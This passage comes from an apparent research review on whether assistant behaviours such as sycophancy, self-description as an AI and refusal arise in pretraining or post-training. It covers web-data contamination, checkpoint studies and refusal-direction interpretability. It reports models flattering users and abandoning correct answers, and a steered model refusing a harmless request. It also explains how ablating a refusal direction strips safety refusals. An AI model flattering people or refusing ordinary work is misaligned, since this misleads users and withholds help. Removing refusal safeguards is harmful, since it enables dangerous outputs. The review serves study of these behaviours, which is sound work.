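Outsiders can inspect much of this mixture. NVIDIA's *Stage 0*, a guide to repeating the pretraining, lists four categories without open data: two of code, one of academic text, and one that combines Reddit with older web collections. Together they make up about 19% of each phase. None of the four is an SFT-style category, but the final 33 billion tokens, used to extend the length of text the model can handle, included more SFT-style data that NVIDIA has not released.

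### Assistant text on the open web

A developer who adds no instruction data may still collect a lot of model-written text by accident. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) ran a detector on posts from the blogging site Medium. From January to November 2022, the detector flagged about 1.82% of posts, which is also the rate at which it wrongly flags human writing there. The share began to rise rapidly in December, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

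The best measurement of AI-generated text across the web as a whole comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They took 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for pretraining. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

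Detectors make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag can't be used directly. The basic relationship is

share flagged = (AI share × detection rate) + (human share × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI pages, wrongly flags 3% of human ones, and flags 22% of all pages (these numbers are invented). The true AI share is then (0.22 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 25%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors and separate error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated the false-alarm rates partly from pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022, when there was little AI text.

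Even after the correction, the estimated AI share for 2019 is between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on how central a site is to the web, and most of that is presumably error. The estimate for languages other than English relies on one detector, because the other caught only about 15% of AI text in a multilingual test. But an error of a few points would not change the overall conclusion.

The AI text is unevenly spread, which matters for anyone building a corpus. Visokay and colleagues put its share at 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The share was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. It was 11.6% among the few hundred sites that the rest of the web links to most, and 27.5% among the least connected sites.

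The share of AI text in a new model's web data may be lower or higher than a quarter. A developer may combine snapshots from many years, most of them from before ChatGPT, and will throw away pages that look like spam. But filters for clear, well-organised prose may favour AI text over clumsy human writing. The figure is also a share of pages, and it includes pages that a person wrote and a model only revised.

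AI-written text is also a much wider category than assistant transcripts. A roofing company's product page may have come from a chatbot without containing a question, an answer or a refusal. It could teach a model the chatbot's style, but little about how to treat a user. Conversely, a journalist's article can quote a chatbot's refusal in full, and a detector may correctly label the article as human-written. For questions about conduct, the number of pages that contain exchanges with a chatbot would be more useful, but the 24% figure doesn't measure that.

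### Keeping model-written text out

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes an attempt to avoid all of this. The company pretrained its base model on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, PDFs, books, journals and public code, and did not intentionally include any text generated by language models. The 3.55 trillion tokens of midtraining came from the same corpus, with more weight on mathematics, science and code. Microsoft AI also excluded Hugging Face and similar sites, where people share models and training datasets, which removed an obvious source of instruction data.

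A detector scores each web page for AI-written text. Staff use these scores and their own inspection to find sites with a lot of it, and remove those sites entirely. Language models still help prepare the corpus, for instance by choosing which sections of a science page to keep, but they can't add words of their own.

Removing whole sites works well for content farms, but less well for sites where people and models both write. The most central sites in the study by Visokay and colleagues include large platforms such as WordPress.org and Wix. Removing a platform because 11.6% of its pages contain AI text would also remove the other 88.4%, so a developer would probably keep the whole platform. Microsoft AI also removes duplicates by keeping only the latest copy of each page from Common Crawl, so if someone has used a chatbot to rewrite an old page, it keeps the rewritten version and discards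 the original.

Code is a bigger gap. It makes up 54.6% of the pretraining mix and 55% of midtraining, and most of it comes from GitHub, with a cut-off of June 2025. By then programmers had been using GitHub's AI coding assistant for about four years. Microsoft AI's filters for GitHub remove duplicates, low-quality files and files that ordinary software generates, but the report describes no filter for code that language models wrote. The data also includes discussions of proposed code changes, where an agent's explanation of its own work can look much like a programmer's.

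Suppose that 5% of the 4.5 trillion tokens of general web text were AI text that the detector missed. The model would then have read 225 billion tokens of AI text, about 200 times the amount of Tülu 3 data in Olmo 3's midtraining. The 5% is only an illustration, and most of that text would be articles and advertisements rather than conversations. But Microsoft AI claims only that it made an effort to remove AI text, not that the model never saw any.

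No filter of this kind removes what people have written about AI, either. The corpus runs into 2025 and 2026, so it is bound to include news stories about chatbots, complaints about their refusals and advice on how to get round them. A model could learn from these how an assistant is supposed to behave without being trained on any genuine transcripts.

Even so, Microsoft AI's model is much closer to the older idea of a base model than Nemotron or Olmo is. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, also supports this. It says that Microsoft used the synthetic training text in SFT and RL, and that for pretraining it used models only to classify and label material. Post-training also included conversations from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, with users' messages as prompts.

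### Reading what the developer has disclosed

Most developers publish far less than this, so an audit often begins with a few pages of vague description. The late stages are the most important to read closely, because they often contain instruction data and a report may cover them in a single paragraph. Instruction data may also be labelled "synthetic", "rephrased", "question-and-answer" or "high-quality", all of which can refer to text that a language model wrote in reply to a prompt.

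Percentages are easier to compare when converted into tokens. General SFT-style data made up only 1.6% of Nemotron's first phase, but 1.6% of 15 trillion tokens is 240 billion. It also helps to check how often the model was trained on each text. Microsoft AI's model went through its mathematics data more than five times on average, but was trained on only about half of the available general web text.

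Documents about the same model may contradict each other. The latest cut-off in Microsoft AI's technical report is March 2026, for books and journals. Microsoft's summary mentions data collected as late as July 2026, but gives the model's release date as 2 June. The summary may cover a later version, since the model reached the European market only in August. An auditor should therefore note which version of a model each document describes, and test that version.

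### Sampling from an empty prompt

If a base model's documentation doesn't describe its training data, the model's output can provide some evidence. When a language model receives only the marker for the start of a text, it generates an opening that reflects the documents it was trained on. A base model that opens with a user's question and a polite answer has therefore probably been trained on many such exchanges.

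Samples from 2024 gave clues to several models' training data. The most likely output of the Llama 3 8B base model was a multiple-choice arithmetic question followed by the answer. It looked like an automatically generated exercise, which ordinary web pages rarely contain. Microsoft's Phi-3, known to have been trained on a lot of synthetic data, produced a question about a text-editing command and a reply in the style of ChatGPT. OLMo 1.7, known to have been annealed on Flan, produced a programming question like those on Stack Exchange.

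The method also missed cases where the answer was known. JetMoE's developers said they had annealed it in the same way as MiniCPM, but its most likely output was the opening of an ordinary C program. OpenHermes, a version of Mistral fine-tuned on a large set of instructions, code and mathematics, produced the start of an article on how to build a birdhouse. One possible reason is that a model fine-tuned only on response tokens gets no practice at opening a conversation.

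Other results were hard to interpret. Google's Gemma repeated its start marker endlessly. The Mistral base model listed things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma, which could mean that it was trained on little instruction data or that the test missed it. Llama 2 produced a tagged programming question, but people have been posting those on forums for years, so this is weak evidence of assistant data. OLMo's question is weak evidence for the same reason, and it seems convincing mainly because we already know about Flan.

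One problem is that these were single outputs, built by taking the most likely continuation. Suppose 5% of documents begin with "Question" and no other word begins more than 2%. "Question" is then the most likely first word, even though 95% of documents begin with something else. Formulaic data can therefore dominate the output while making up very little of the corpus, and more varied conversations can be common in the corpus without ever appearing in the output.

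It is better to draw many random samples and count what turns up. If a fraction p of a model's documents are assistant transcripts, and its samples reflect that fraction, the chance of seeing at least one in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the model's samples are transcripts, 300 samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are, the same chance takes about 3,000 samples. The samples should use a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures produce more of the rarer kinds of text but distort the proportions.

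Even then, the counts measure the corpus only indirectly. A model tends to reflect what it saw last, so instruction data from annealing may appear more often than its share of all training would suggest. The counts are also by document, and short conversations make up a larger share of documents than of tokens. If hundreds of samples contain transcripts, the model has almost certainly learned from such text, but it may have done so even if none do.

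### Chat formats and dates

Another test is to give the model a request in several chat formats. Testing only with the standard special tokens is not enough, because Olmo 3 learned from conversations separated only by blank lines. The test should also include plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" or "Instruction" and "Answer".

A sensible answer is weak evidence by itself. Patel and colleagues gave the "Instruction" and "Answer" labels to models trained only on web documents, and those models also responded reasonably well. The web contains enough interviews, exams and advice columns for a model to learn what should follow such a label. Habits typical of chatbots are stronger evidence, such as stopping neatly when the answer is complete, offering further help, or refusing in the stock phrases of a commercial assistant.

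The tester can also ask the model for its name. If a base model answers with the name of another company's assistant, its training data probably included that assistant's transcripts. However, the model could also have learned that answer from articles about the assistant, and the tester can't tell from the answer whether the developer added the transcripts on purpose or collected them unintentionally from the web.

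A training data cut-off before December 2022 rules out ChatGPT's answers, the largest source of accidental transcripts. But a model may have different cut-offs for different kinds of data. Microsoft AI lists June 2025 for GitHub code, September 2025 for web pages, December 2025 for PDFs and March 2026 for books and journals. The dates of a crawl also don't show when the pages were written. Microsoft's crawl ran from February 2024 to December 2025, but it will have picked up many much older pages.

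A researcher can search older text for particular phrases. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes an index of about 600 billion tokens from 14 sources, including Reddit, scientific papers, self-published fiction and general web pages. Sources that could be filtered by date stop at December 2022. If a supposed chatbot phrase is common in this index, people were already using it, and a base model could have learned it from them. If the phrase is missing but the base model readily produces it, the model more likely learned it from newer text. The index is much smaller than a modern training corpus, so a missing phrase may still have appeared before 2023.

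A base model with an early date may still have been trained on instruction data, since Flan's method and the set of search questions behind half of the FineInstructions pairs both date from 2021. But an early date excludes most text by and about modern chatbots, so an old model such as the first LLaMA is a useful comparison when the behaviour in question is typical of a chatbot.

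## Testing for the behaviour before post-training

Documentation and samples show what a base model may have learned. To find out whether it learned a particular behaviour, researchers can measure that behaviour in the base model and in any earlier checkpoints the developer has released. This test of origin takes the fewest resources because it requires no retraining.

A base model may not respond to a request at all. Researchers then have to elicit a response with a prompt or a little training, either of which can produce the behaviour they are testing for.

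### What each method adds

A plain prompt adds the least to the request. The researcher writes the request as ordinary text, perhaps with the labels "Question" and "Answer", and lets the base model continue it. A chat template adds the finished assistant's special tokens, which may carry no meaning for a base model that wasn't trained on them.

Base models respond better when the prompt includes examples. The best-known prompt of this kind is URIAL (Lin and colleagues, 2023). It contains an instruction to be helpful, honest and safe, followed by three ordinary requests with good answers and one unsafe request with a refusal. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) deleted the requests from this prompt and kept the answers. Two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, performed about as well with the shortened prompt as with the full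 one. With only the labels "Query" and "Answer", the models' responses were relevant but much worse. The examples seem to help mainly by showing what a good answer looks like.

The same researchers then tried light training with a method they call Response Tuning. SFT trains a model to produce a response r to a prompt x, while Response Tuning leaves out the prompt:

SFT: loss = −Σ log p(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

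Response Tuning: loss = −Σ log p(rₜ | r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Response Tuning trains a model on responses without their prompts, so the model can't learn from it which responses go with which prompts. Human judges accepted 5% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 805 instructions before any tuning, 97% after Response Tuning on 52,000 responses, and 99% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same responses with their prompts. With 1,000 responses from the LIMA dataset, they accepted 87% after Response Tuning and 93% after SFT. Including the prompts did help the model follow detailed instructions. On a test that counts individual requirements, it met 77% of them after SFT and 69% after Response Tuning.

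An and colleagues also mixed between 100 and 500 refusals into sets of 1,000 responses, still without any prompts. Models trained on these sets refused unsafe requests much more often than models trained without the refusals. This suggests that the base models could already recognise an unsafe request. But each refusal explained which safety rule applied, so the refusals themselves taught the models to associate certain subjects with refusing.

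| Method | What it adds | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A familiar kind of document | The behaviour is a likely continuation of such text |
| Chat template | Markers for each speaker's turn | The behaviour appears in the assistant's usual format, which the base model may have seen before |
| Examples in the prompt | A style, and anything the examples demonstrate | The model can produce the behaviour without a change to its weights |
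| Response Tuning | New weights that favour certain responses | The model can match these responses to prompts without training on the pairs |

### When the behaviour only seems to be there

A base model that refuses a dangerous request under URIAL may just be copying its prompt, which includes a statement that the assistant can decline some topics and a refusal as one of its four examples. A fairer test would remove the statement and the refusal and keep the other three examples.

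A prompt can also supply a behaviour in less obvious ways. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) studied whether models describe themselves as AI. She found 765 continuations in which the OLMo 2 1B base checkpoints did so, but 74% of them came from one of her five kinds of prompt, the opening of a story about a chatbot. When she asked the model directly, it described itself as AI 0.8% of the time. The base model could write dialogue for a fictional AI, but it rarely spoke as an AI by default.

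Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is also easy to overestimate. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) placed a sentence naming one of the answers before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it moved the model towards that answer. One version said that a professor had chosen the answer. A neutral version, "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the same effect. Much of the apparent deference to the professor is therefore a response to seeing the letter B.

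Uncertainty can also look like sycophancy. Yao and colleagues define a model's lead as the log-odds by which it prefers its own answer to the suggested one, and the push as the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if

push ≥ lead

A suggestion that pushes a model by 2 is enough to overturn a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Post-training typically made the lead two to twenty times as large, so a base model may change its answer more often than the finished assistant even if the suggestion moves both equally. Yao and colleagues therefore compare models on questions where their leads are similar.

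Even when the prompt adds nothing, the base model may have learned the behaviour from assistant data. Testing only the final base model can't rule this out, but testing earlier checkpoints may show when the behaviour appeared.

### Following a behaviour through the checkpoints

People usually blame preference training for sycophancy, since human raters often prefer agreeable answers. To find out when it develops, Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, 504 of them from pretraining. Each trial had four steps:

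1. The user describes something they did, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asks whether it was wrong or acceptable.
2. The researchers write the assistant's verdict themselves. They run each story twice, once with each verdict.
3. The user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark.
4. The model gives a second verdict, and the researchers read off the probability of each answer.

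They measure how far the model gives way as

capitulation = P(switch after disagreement) − P(switch after neutral remark)

The neutral remark is an important control because, at the end of its main pretraining run, Olmo 3 7B had a 46% chance of abandoning the verdict even when the user had not disagreed.

Olmo 3 7B's capitulation score was 0.24 at that point. It rose to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix, and was 0.54 in the finished base model. Post-training then lowered it in the Instruct version and raised it in the Think version, by about 0.15 or less. Someone who tested only the base model and the finished assistant would correctly conclude that sycophancy came before post-training, but might wrongly attribute it to ordinary web text. The instruction data may have caused the rise, but the share of mathematics and code increased at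 the same time, so the cause is uncertain.

Other models changed differently during training. Apertus v1 8B stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, although its data included some instruction-style text. The base model scored 0.10, rising to 0.27 after SFT and 0.30 in the final version. K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave way at its first available checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over the next 52. Across 29 models, the score typically changed by 0.11 between the base model and the final version, rising in some models and falling in others.

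These averages are a poor guide to which questions a model gives way on. In the story about the peanuts, the user's disagreement raised the chance of a switch from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own Instruct model, although both are built on the Llama 3.1 8B base. In general, once Huang and Cai had allowed for how each model answered without pressure, knowing where a base model gave way reduced the error in predicting where its final version would do so by only about 3%. Base models may therefore already be sycophantic overall, while post-training largely determines which questions trigger the sycophancy.

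The choice of test matters as well. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on the same stages of three open models. These are their scores for Olmo 3 7B, in per cent:

| What the model does | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
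| Flatters or indulges users who ask for advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

SFT appears to reduce sycophancy on one test and increase it on the other two. DPO adds only a few points to each test score, which supports the authors' argument that preference training isn't the main cause. But on the opinion test, the largest rise came from the RL stage after DPO, so a study of preference training alone would miss it.

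Missing checkpoints can even reverse a result. On the test of correct answers, where lower is better, SFT more than doubled the score of another model, SmolLM3, from 24.5% after midtraining to 53.4%. Without the midtraining checkpoint, SFT would look like a modest improvement, because the base model scored 65.9%.

Yao and colleagues reached a different conclusion about objections. They let each model choose its own answer, then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could measure mostly kept their correct answers. After post-training, models gave up many more, including over half of those they had held least firmly. However, when the user named an alternative answer, the Llama 3.1 base model gave way about half the time. This is closer to the result of Huang and Cai, whose users also named the opposite verdict. The results may also differ because Huang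 and Cai wrote the first answer themselves, and a model may give up an answer more easily if it would not have chosen it.

Šekrst's curve for self-description looks much clearer. OLMo 2 1B never described itself as an AI when tested at 1 billion tokens of training, but sometimes did by 147 billion. The rate then stayed between about 0.5% and 3.6% until pretraining ended at 4 trillion tokens. It was 1.8% in the final base model, 31.1% after SFT and 33.8% in the finished assistant.

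Šekrst found the behaviour 17 times as often after SFT as in the base model, but she had tested the base model with plain text and the later versions with their chat template. When she removed the template, the rate after SFT fell from 31.1% to 7.1%. Most of the increase therefore depends on having both the training and the template. If she had tested every version only in plain text, she would have found a much smaller effect of SFT.

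### When the answer format hides an ability

A base model can also fail a test because it doesn't know how to answer. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed how large this error can be. They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Some developers had begun adding instruction data to pretraining in late 2023, so the researchers divided the models at November of that year and estimated

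accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are at equal computing power. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave all the models the same further training. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from chance.

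To find out what the newer models had been better at, the researchers changed the format of the questions. In the usual multiple-choice format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. In the alternative, called a cloze test, it sees only the question, and its answer is the option whose text it considers most probable. The table shows the newer models' advantage in percentage points:

| Test | Multiple choice | Cloze | Multiple choice after equal training |
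|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC (school science) | 12.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The older models apparently knew about as much as the newer ones but were worse at choosing the letter of the right answer. The Pythia models, whose training text predates ChatGPT, are an extreme case. They did no better than guessing on MMLU at any size, but after the extra training they followed the same trend as Qwen 1.5, which had instruction data in its pretraining mix.

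As a check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of the older models on the same data and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, an advantage much like that of the newer models. Training both the copies and the originals further reduced the gap to 0.6 points on each test.

The evidence that the older models already had the ability is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. On MMLU, changing the question format removed the gap without any training. For GSM8K, the models were trained three times on 200 million tokens of worked mathematics, which could have taught them new skills.

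Researchers need to be even more careful when they use this method to study how a model behaves. If they train every base model on the same refusals, every model will learn to refuse, and the differences they wanted to study may disappear. The shared training should teach only the answer format, for example with harmless questions and no refusals. It also makes sense to report results from before this training, because a difference in earlier assistant data may be what the researchers are looking for.

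### When the effect of pretraining is hidden

A base model can sometimes have the right format and still show no sign of something it learned. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) created this situation deliberately in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*. They continued pretraining four base models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion) for 25 billion tokens. They did this twice for each model, once on clean data and once with five copies of the test questions and answers from GSM8K and MBPP, a programming test, scattered through the first 2 billion tokens.

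Scores on the leaked tests jumped at first. After the remaining 23 billion tokens of clean data, the difference between the two versions had almost disappeared. The researchers then trained both versions further with either SFT or RL, using only the tests' official training questions. The advantage of the contaminated models partly returned:

| Advantage of the contaminated model | After SFT | After RL |
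|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B on GSM8K | No more than 2 points | About 4 points |
| The three larger models on the leaked tests | Over 2 points, and more than after RL | Over 2 points |
| Similar tests that had not leaked | No increase | A smaller increase than on the leaked tests |

Model size had opposite effects after the two kinds of training. Kocyigit and Yildirim compared the advantage on GSM8K, the leaked test, with the advantage on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. After SFT, larger models gained more on GSM8K than on GSMPlus. After RL, the difference shrank with size and became negative. The researchers suggest that RL turned the leaked material into more general skill. However, the altered problems closely resemble the leaked ones, so a gain on them is only modest evidence of better reasoning.

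The numbers are also small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so if two models each solve about half of them, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1319) ≈ 3.8 points

A gap of 2 or 3 points in a single model could therefore be chance. The pattern is more convincing because it appeared in nearly every model, but the researchers' intervals don't account for chance differences between training runs.

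If the effect is real, comparing the model before and after post-training would wrongly credit the effect to post-training. The same mistake could have been made with the question-and-answer pairs that Cheng and colleagues added to pretraining. The two base models score about the same and then receive the same clean post-training, so any difference between the finished models must come from the earlier data or from chance. If a base model doesn't show a behaviour, that is therefore weak evidence that pretraining did not contribute to it.

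### A protocol for testing base models

These studies suggest a procedure that avoids most of the errors:

1. **Use several prompts and report each one separately.** Include a direct question, a few different wordings and a neutral control. Leave out any instruction or example that demonstrates the behaviour. If the behaviour appears only in stories about chatbots, an average over all prompts will hide this.
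2. **Test every checkpoint in the same formats.** Run the base model with plain labels and with the chat template, and do the same with the finished assistant. This separates the effect of training from the effect of the template.
3. **Check that the model understands the task.** Huang and Cai used questions with known answers for this, and some early Olmo 3 checkpoints failed in the chat template. Count unusable answers separately. When Yang and colleagues found malformed answers from base models on the advice test, they recalculated the scores using only coherent ones.
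4. **Include a base model whose data is known.** Šekrst searched Pythia's training corpus and found no instance of "as an AI language model" in 383 billion tokens. Pythia's rare descriptions of itself as an AI all turned out to be accidental. Pythia is also a weak model by current standards, so a checkpoint of the model under study from just before instruction data entered is a useful second comparison.
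5. **If the model still fails, try light training.** Give every model the same training, without examples of the behaviour, and report the results before and after.
6. **Give confidence intervals.** Twenty-five answers to each of ten questions are not 250 independent observations, so the interval should come from resampling the questions. A result of zero needs an interval too: if a model refuses none of 100 unrelated requests, its true refusal rate could still be about 3%. When comparing two checkpoints on the same questions, calculate the difference for each question first, which usually gives a narrower interval.

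## Comparing internal mechanisms: the case of refusal

When post-training makes a model refuse more often, it may have strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base model already had, or built a separate one that now produces most of its refusals. Refusal rates can't distinguish these two cases, so researchers have to compare what happens inside the base and post-trained models. Refusal suits this comparison because a simple change to a model's internal state can switch it on or off.

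### A direction for refusal

As a model processes a token, each layer represents it as a list of numbers called activations. In OLMo 2 1B, each list has 2,048 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. A direction is one way of moving through that space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded its activations just after each instruction, and calculated

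r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

This gives a different r for each layer and token position, so they kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts. They then changed the model's activations h in two ways:

adding the direction: h′ = h + r

removing it: h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, and h · r̂ measures how far h extends along r̂. Removing the part of h along r̂ leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if h is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

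Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. The direction therefore has a causal effect on whether these models refuse.

However, the subtraction alone doesn't guarantee this, because the two sets of requests also differ in subject matter. The same calculation would produce a direction even in a model that never refused anything. Arditi and colleagues measured the chat models' directions in four corresponding base models and found that the base models' activations also aligned with these directions on harmful prompts, but not on harmless ones. They concluded that post-training repurposes a direction that already exists. Their measurements show that the base models represent harmful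 and harmless requests differently. To find out whether the base models also use the direction to refuse, researchers have to change it and see whether the refusals change.

### Base models that refuse

Arditi and colleagues assumed that base models don't refuse harmful requests. Later in 2024, other researchers tested this on three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). They gave each one 100 harmful requests and counted answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Their chat versions refused 90% and 3%, respectively.

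The researchers then used 32 pairs of requests to calculate a refusal direction for each base model and each chat model, and applied both directions to the base model. With either one added, the base models refused over 88% of harmful requests. In Qwen and Gemma, removing either one nearly eliminated refusals. Because a direction from the chat model controlled refusal in a model that had no chat training, the researchers inferred that post-training had strengthened an existing mechanism.

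LLaMA 1 gave a different result. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests, and removing the refusal direction hardly changed that. In Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, removing Vicuna's own direction stopped the refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not. Vicuna's refusals explained at length why a request was wrong, while LLaMA 1's were blunt. When the researchers added LLaMA 1's own direction to the base model, it often said that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help.

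### LLaMA 1 as a natural experiment

LLaMA 1's web text predates ChatGPT, so the model can't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later and could have learned from them. If their pretraining data included chatbot refusals, that would explain why their base models refuse in the style of a chatbot and share a refusal direction with their chat versions. The comparison with LLaMA 1 resembles a natural experiment, because the models' possible exposure to chatbot refusals varied without researchers arranging it.

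But the models differ in other ways too. LLaMA 1 was less competent and sometimes just repeated the request, so its refusals may have been too erratic for the method to find a single direction. A different group of developers made its chat version, whereas Qwen's and Gemma's developers did both pretraining and post-training themselves and may have used similar material in each. The comparison also includes only one older model and two newer ones, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 56 models when they compared older and newer models on benchmarks.

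The later models' pretraining data also makes it hard to attribute their refusals to ordinary web text. Qwen 1.5 had instruction data in its pretraining mix, which would explain why its base model could answer in the chat template without any adjustment. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". If such a filter removes passages where someone complies with a dangerous request, refusals make up a larger share of what remains, even if nobody adds any.

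The prompts may also have encouraged refusals. For all three base models, they labelled the answer as coming from an "assistant", and human assistants in ordinary text also turn down improper requests. One of the researchers later ran a similar test on Pythia 12B, whose training text also predates ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, and 100% after an opening line that described a helpful and polite AI assistant. Many of these answers were again statements of inability. People commonly write "Sorry, I can't help with that" online, often because they don't know the answer, but it is counted as a refusal when refusals are identified by their opening phrases.

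Some of the original finding still holds. Base models can refuse harmful requests much more often than harmless ones, and a model can learn some form of refusal without seeing ChatGPT's answers. So chat training doesn't always have to teach refusal from scratch. For two models, we also know that the chat model's refusal direction works in the base model, but we don't know whether those two learned it from text written by people or by another assistant.

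### Does the chat model still depend on the old direction?

A chat model's direction may work in its base model without the reverse being true. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran the reverse test. They removed each base model's direction from its chat model and measured refusals on 100 harmful requests:

| Chat model | Unchanged | Own direction removed | Base model's direction removed |
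|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% |

Du and colleagues concluded that base models' directions transfer poorly. That is right for Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen, removing the base model's direction stopped most of the refusals. Adding the directions to harmless requests gave a less clear result for Qwen. Its own direction raised refusals from 3% to 68%, and the base model's raised them to 27%. But addition is a less even comparison than removal, because a shorter r has less effect when added, whereas removal uses only its direction.

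The Llama result is harder to interpret than it looks, because removing the base model's own direction lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. If the direction hardly controlled refusals in the base model, we wouldn't expect it to control them in the chat model.

Gemma is the more informative case because the same base model appeared in the 2024 experiment. In that experiment, removing either model's refusal direction stopped the base model's refusals. In the chat model, removing the base model's direction left most refusals in place. Possibly the base model refuses using direction A, while the chat model uses A together with a new direction B. Removing A from the chat model would leave B, which may be enough for it to refuse. Removing the combined direction from the base model would still weaken A. If this explanation is right, post-training reused an old mechanism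 and added to it.

The same study also calculated a direction for whether a statement is true, and in Llama this direction was very similar before and after post-training. Adding the base model's truth direction changed the chat model's answers about as much as adding the chat model's own. The method can therefore detect a mechanism that post-training has left unchanged, which makes the change in the refusal direction more credible.

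### Models with open data

None of these studies could check the base models' training data in full, but researchers can do so for the Olmo models. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested OLMo 2 1B on 60 harmful requests at each released stage. The base model rarely refused, and removing its refusal direction made almost no difference. After SFT, the model refused nearly all of the requests, and removing the direction had a clear effect. The effect was larger after DPO, although the direction had changed little since SFT.

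OLMo 2's midtraining mix contained the Flan instruction data, so a model can evidently learn to follow instructions without also learning to refuse. But Labunets notes that the released checkpoints differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one stage. The model has only 1 billion parameters, so the results may also not hold for larger models.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared directions in Olmo 3 7B before and after post-training. The measure is cosine similarity:

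cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity between the base model's direction and the finished Instruct model's was 0.155. Two random directions in a space this large would typically have a similarity of about 0.01, and 95% of comparisons with a more realistic random baseline fell below 0.07. The base model's direction is therefore related to the final one, but only weakly. Separate halves of the prompts gave nearly the same direction within each model, so noisy measurement doesn't explain the low similarity.

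The model's representation of moral content changed much less. The similarity between the base and post-trained versions was about 0.76, and nearly all the change happened during SFT. The paper often contrasts the refusal figure of 0.155 with a figure of 0.999 for moral content, but the latter compares checkpoints within pretraining. The fair comparison across post-training is 0.155 with 0.76, still a large gap.

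Reblitz-Richardson also found that the similarity between the early direction and the final one stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 earlier checkpoints. Those checkpoints came from the long-context extension, after the model had seen the assistant conversations in midtraining, so they can't show whether the weak early direction came from web text or from those conversations. A comparison from just before midtraining would be more useful. The final direction also comes from a model that refused only 25% of the harmful test requests.

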